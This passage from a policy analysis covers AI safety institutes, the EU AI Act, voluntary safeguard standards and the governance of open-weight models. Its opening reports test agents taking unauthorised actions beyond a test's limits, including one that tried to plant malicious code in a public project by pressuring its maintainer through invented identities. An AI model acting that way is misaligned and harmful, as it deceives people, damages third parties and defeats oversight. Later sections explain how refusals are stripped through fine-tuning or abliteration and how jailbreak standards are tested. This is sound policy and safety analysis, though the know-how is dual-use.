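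The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The rates are only a rough guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

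In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm but admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

The institute ended the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they appeared to the agents to have no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly.

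OpenAI (2026) said in August that two outside partners had also reported its models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. A model without safeguards is dangerous to run, so an institute needs secure facilities as well as permission to test it.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The institute resumed most of its work around 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert. The interruption lasted a third to a half as long as open-weight models' recent lag at hacking. It probably helps explain why the institute had not published its planned follow-up on Kimi K3 by the end of October, since Moonshot was due to release the weights the day before the alert.

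The new controls might make tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the whole internet. The institute says it wants to preserve realism, but it may have to accept somewhat less informative results to avoid endangering strangers.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the powers that the other two bodies lack. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand access, including to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

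A developer that refuses can face a fine. The maximum, *F*, depends on the company's worldwide annual turnover, *T*:

*F* = max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million).

The fixed amount is the limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, which is large enough for its board to take seriously.

Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in its first four months of enforcement. Under its separate law on online platforms, it took two years to fine X after opening a case, so the lack of fines here is weak evidence of whether the powers work. The possibility of a fine may also lead developers to cooperate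 in ways that outsiders mostly wouldn't see.

Under the Act, developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. They must notify the Office of models trained with very large amounts of computing, and it can act once a model is on the market. Acting after release works better for closed models than for open-weight ones, because a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also places some duties on businesses that modify models, but criminals will not comply with them.

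### Whether access should be compulsory

Britain has no equivalent law. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still has no statutory powers over them. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing in October 2026 to push for tougher security and international regulation. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill.

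In the United States, no statute sets out the institute's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a proposal that would let the institute do somewhat more of its present work, but argues that money alone might not give it the authority to do its job. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

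The administration has moved a little. That month it announced a new task force, which CBS News called a "Super Intelligence Force". According to The Straits Times, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. In September, Trump had asked companies only for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will check that they do it.

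The Ada Lovelace Institute based its case for compulsory powers on the comparison with drug regulation. The events of 2026 add the more basic reason that a tester without a legal right to a model can lose access to it overnight. Voluntary testing also lets a company decline when it expects a bad result. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to decline, although xAI, whose Grok did poorly in FAR.AI's tests, signed up with CAISI.

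Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point out that companies have already given testers inside information and models without safeguards. A company that fears a fine or a ban might hand over only what the law requires and have lawyers check every answer. Its staff would be less likely to mention a weakness they had just found, and repairs might take longer than OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent.

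Cooperation was also much faster to arrange than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2026. The British institute published its first test results about six months after it was founded. Companies sometimes want their models tested. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

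These are good arguments against replacing cooperation with legal demands, but not against adding a legal minimum. A law could guarantee access to a version of the model without safeguards and still leave companies free to share more. It could also protect the institute's right to publish, with exceptions for details that would help attackers. Protecting that right would not make companies less willing to answer technical questions unless they had been relying on the institute to withhold bad results.

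The case for letting the institutes themselves block releases is weaker. A company has a reason to hide problems from a tester that can block its releases. A government could give that decision to a separate regulator and have the institute supply the evidence. The regulator would need clear criteria, and there is no agreement yet on how much danger is acceptable.

A British law might not have helped much in September anyway. Britain would have required companies to share a model while a government more important to them asked them not to. Britain could have banned the sale of untested models, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Only an agreement between the two governments could have secured access to it.

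### A foreign open-weight model

Compulsory powers have the least effect on the releases critics worry about most. The American framework depends on developers volunteering, and a Chinese company is very unlikely to submit its best model to the NSA. A British licensing law would bind companies that do business in Britain. But Moonshot or Z.ai could publish weights from China without British approval, and people in Britain could download them from a website in a third country.

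The EU's position is slightly better. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market, and its safety duties cover the largest models even if they are open-weight. The Commission could demand information from a Chinese developer or order it to withdraw a model. The developer would have a reason to comply if it wanted European customers, but it could ignore a fine if it had no customers or assets in Europe.

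After the release, an institute can still download the weights of such a model without anyone's permission and test it by modifying it as an attacker would. No company or foreign government can withdraw the institute's copy. This is better access than an institute usually gets to a closed model, but everyone else gets it at the same time.

Getting access before a model's release requires the developer's cooperation. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, which shows that a Chinese developer may accept a short delay. An institute could ask to be one of those partners. CAISI is badly placed to ask, because its duties include looking for backdoors in rival countries' models and promoting American dominance. The British institute might have a better chance, though a Chinese company could reasonably suspect that the institute's findings would reach the US government.

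## What standards can change before and after release

A technical standard describes in writing how to do something, such as test a model or report an accident. The institutes can write standards even where they cannot block a release. These standards may be voluntary, but customers, insurers and courts can make them expensive to ignore. That pressure matters to a company with money and a reputation to protect, but hardly at all to someone running an altered model at home.

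### How a voluntary standard gains force

The quickest way is probably through purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the American government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help federal agencies test AI systems on USAi, a GSA platform where they can try AI products before adopting them. GSA expects the work to produce guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. By June, more than 25 agencies were using the platform, and 16 more were due to join by the end of the year (Bordoloi, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, 2026).

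The agreement does not require AI companies to do anything. But if an agency used a checklist to ask sellers whether they had tested their models against known jailbreaks, it could respond to a poor answer by buying from a competitor, which would give sellers a reason to run the tests. GSA oversees more than $116 billion in federal contracts, although AI accounts for only part of that. However, a seller might improve only the version it sells to the government, which would not help the public.

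So far, the agreement shows how a standard could gain force more than it shows that one has. It covers performance, security and how well products work for federal staff, but the announcements include nothing about whether a criminal could misuse the same model.

Private contracts can have a similar effect. A bank that buys a chatbot can require the supplier to follow a NIST guide, and the supplier can demand the same from the company whose model it uses. The guide is still voluntary for everyone else, but the bank can claim compensation if its supplier ignores it.

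An insurer can charge a jeweller less for using a safe with a TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped to fund in the 1890s. An insurer could likewise offer an AI company better terms for passing an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. Its co-authors include people from the AI Underwriting Company and from UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. There is little public evidence yet that insurers have changed a leading developer's safeguards.

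Courts can use a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they can also demand more than an industry usually does. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs lacked them. A developer that skipped a cheap, well-known precaution could be held liable for the same reason. However, the victim would have to connect the harm to the developer's failure, which is difficult if a criminal used a private copy that someone else had altered.

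Finally, a legislature can give a voluntary document legal effect. The EU's AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who don't sign the code must show compliance another way.

### Whom a standard can reach

| | What a standard could ask for | How someone could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Tests without safeguards; a delay before publishing weights | Repeat the tests or audit the company | Cannot change copies people already have |
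| Hosting site or cloud provider | Filters, customer checks, removal of altered models | Try the service as a customer | Users can move to another host |
| Business that adapts a model | New safety tests after fine-tuning | Test the finished product | May not know that its changes weakened refusals |
| Private user | Almost nothing | Nobody can see what the user does | Has no reason to comply |

Standards could greatly help businesses that adapt models. The TamperBench experiments found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a company that does this by accident would normally want to know. Requiring companies to repeat the refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning would catch many of these accidents at little cost.

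### Standards for testing before release

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, published a second draft of its general guidance on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The draft advised developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk, manage it before release and respond to misuse afterwards. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), where "AISI" means the US institute, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed the fuller advice for other companies in the supply chain.

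An open-weight developer can follow the guide's advice on anticipating and measuring misuse as well as any other developer. It can remove the refusals from its own model, test the modified version and keep the weights private if the results are bad. It can do little to respond to misuse after release, so following the guide would mean doing most of the work beforehand.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* are voluntary, and NIST invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the US AI Safety Institute that June, and NIST lists no final version among the institute's releases. With no certificate or inspector, an outsider could check whether a developer followed the guidelines only by comparing them with what the developer chose to publish. A common format would make that comparison easier, and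 in July 2026 NIST released draft templates for public documents about AI systems.

Later work has focused on measurement. In December 2025, members of the international network met companies and researchers in San Diego, and two months later the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work, including the draft guide AI 800-2. CAISI wrote in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it wanted to make tests more valid, transparent and reproducible.

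To make a result reproducible, testers have to disclose details such as the exact version of the model, the number of attempts and how much computing power it could use. A low token limit, for example, can make a capable model look harmless. Another institute can check whether a tester followed the practices by repeating the test, but it cannot make a company act on the result. The network's members also don't share all the same goals, and CAISI said it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

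### Measuring uplift

Automated tests do not show what a person could achieve with a model's help. CAISSI took up this problem in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026. The publication opened a draft guide, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February 2027.

The usual way to measure uplift is to give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share who succeed with the model and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share who succeed without it, the uplift is

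*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose 18 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it. The measured uplift is 16 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points. The model might be useless or might more than double the success rate. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 people instead of 100, and in a biology study many of them would need supervised laboratory time. A good standard is valuable because without one a developer could run a small study, find no statistically significant uplift and announce that its model was safe.

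Two design choices matter especially when a study tests an open-weight model. The participants need a version that does not refuse requests, since criminals can get one. The comparison group should have the best models already available to download, because otherwise the study will measure the total help the model gives instead of the marginal risk of releasing it. Someone checking compliance could look for both choices in the study's published plan before seeing any results.

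### A minimum standard for safeguards

Testers have even less agreement about how to judge safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. The AI Security Institute has proposed a five-step process that starts with the developer stating clearly what its safeguards should achieve. This gives testers a definite claim to check, but a developer that sets an easy target can still pass.

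FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, from July 2026, sets the same target for everyone. Known or easily discoverable jailbreaks of the kinds it covers should not reliably produce usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues built the test from 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources. The components combine in more than 100 million ways, so a tester runs a sample and looks for universal jailbreaks.

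Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the 1,000 random attacks in FAR.AI's first round were a fair sample, a model that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to about 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations, which would be some

0.003 × 100,000,000 = 300,000

universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues themselves say that meeting the standard does not guarantee security.

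According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard relies only on defences that some developers already run. This is its main strength, because a company that fails cannot easily claim that passing is impossible, and a court could use the same reasoning as in the tugboat case. FAR.AI suggests that governments buy only models that meet the standard.

The standard would do much less for open-weight models. FAR.AI mainly recommends screening a model's requests, reasoning and answers, and anyone running a private copy can leave out this screening. A company that hosts an open-weight model could meet the standard, but its certificate would cover the hosted service, not the downloadable model.

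Some standards avoid this problem because they cover the developer's own conduct. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government and informing the public. The guide defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. A network break-in that a criminal orders an altered model to carry out falls outside this definition, so the guide does not help with that danger, but it is no less useful because of it.

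### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The EU has written rules for people who change a model after release. Under the AI Act, most duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

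For ordinary fine-tuning, this has a simple meaning. If the original training used *D* tokens, someone who fine-tunes all *N* weights on *d* tokens crosses the threshold when

6 × *N* × *d* > ⅓ × 6 × *N* × *D*, or *d* > *D* ÷ 3.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The threshold for modifying that model is a third of that, 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. In the TamperBench experiments, 64 harmful examples were enough to make a model of this size highly compliant. If each example had 500 tokens and the attacker went through the set ten times, that would be 320,000 tokens, about one 16-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration involves no further training.

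If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 12.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations. This is far more than removing refusals requires, but only about 1/260,000 of the higher threshold and 1/2,600 of the lower one. At roughly $50 for an attack of that size, reaching the higher threshold would cost about $13 million, and the lower one about $130,000.

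The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies use of more than a third of the original computing. This would make it hard for an official to pursue the maker of an abliterated model. A lawyer might still argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The general test seems to leave room for this argument, since Technology's Legal Edge describes it as a case-by-case assessment.

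The Commission had a sensible reason for choosing a high threshold, since a low one would give a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts many of a major developer's obligations. A lower threshold would also fail to catch people who remove safeguards. Even if it were set at a thousandth of the computing used to train the original model, the attacker with 64 examples would use only about 1/47,000 of that amount. The amount of computing used is a reasonable measure of how much a modifier has added to a model's abilities, but a very poor measure of how much protection they have removed.

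A rule based on behaviour would fit better. It could apply to anyone who publishes a modified model that answers dangerous requests far more often than the original. This would cover models advertised openly as uncensored. It would also cover some models made for legitimate security research, so it would need exceptions. Criminals who modify a model for their own use would ignore the rule.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that modifiers who do cross the threshold have duties only for the modification. If the original provider trains the model further, the result still counts as the same model, so a company cannot shed its duties by fine-tuning a model after testing it.

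### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or for businesses that build on their models. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because it requires some businesses to reach a separate agreement. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations has such risk.

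Under EU rules, the developer of a very capable open-weight model must assess and reduce serious risks, while someone who removes its safeguards for a few dollars generally has no duties as a provider. The EU's best opportunity to reduce those risks is therefore through the original developer, before publication.

### Hosts, tracing and staged release

After release, the sites that distribute models have the most influence. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to host modified models that answer requests for help with weapons, or show them only to verified researchers. It already lets developers require approval before a download.

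The volume is manageable. 10a Labs' figures of 338 new uncensored models a month and 2.4 repackaged copies of each come to about

338 × (1 + 2.4) ≈ 1,150

uploads a month, or 38 a day. Software could send each one a fixed set of dangerous requests and flag those that comply for a person to review. An uploader could respond by describing the model vaguely or by hiding its compliance behind a secret phrase.

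Tracing would help a host that removed an altered model find renamed or repackaged copies, though only on its own site. The simplest method is to compute a short code, or hash, from each file and compare it with a list of known hashes. This finds exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash. A more robust method compares the weights themselves. Fine-tuning and abliteration usually change them only slightly, so an altered copy still resembles its original far more than it resembles an unrelated model. Compression weakens the resemblance but usually doesn't destroy it.

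Cloud companies that run the model for their customers can supervise its use much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out servers usually can't see what customers run on them, and most businesses would not want the company to look. It can still check who its customers are and investigate complaints.

In a staged release, the developer first offers a model through a monitored service, then gives the weights to selected partners, and publishes them only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai and Moonshot have done something close to this over about 11 days. A 60-day standard would add about seven weeks of warning, which is substantial when open-weight models are only four to seven months behind at hacking. But that gain would disappear if another developer published an equally capable model without waiting.

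Withdrawing a download is the weakest measure, although its effect depends partly on the model's size. Thousands of people can store and share a model with eight billion weights on ordinary laptops. Kimi K3 takes up more than a terabyte, so fewer people will keep copies and fewer sites will host them. Hosting rules should therefore work better on the largest open-weight models, at least until smaller models can do the same things.

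### Whether binding the willing is enough

A critic could object that these standards bind only people who would have behaved reasonably anyway. The usual reply is that a few developers and hosts account for most use, so persuading them is enough to change what most people encounter.

The reply is fairly convincing for closed models. If Google and SpaceXAI adopted defences that their competitors already run, someone whom Claude refuses would have fewer other models to turn to. A large customer that insists on the standard would be enough to make either company adopt it, even if the company didn't care much about safety.

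Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, can ignore an American guideline, and a federal purchasing rule would cost it little because it probably sells nothing to American agencies. But many people depend on hosting companies to run a model that large, and some of those companies have American or European customers to lose. A standard for hosting companies could therefore reach many users of a Chinese model without its developer's cooperation. It would not reach someone who rented servers and installed the weights without filters.

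The amount of use is also the wrong measure for the worst dangers. Fraud and sexual images of children do harm through many separate offences, and many offenders will use whatever tools are easiest to find, so if hosts removed those tools, some would give up or use less effective ones. But a pathogen attack would need only one capable group with one private copy, even if 99% of other users had a model with working safeguards.
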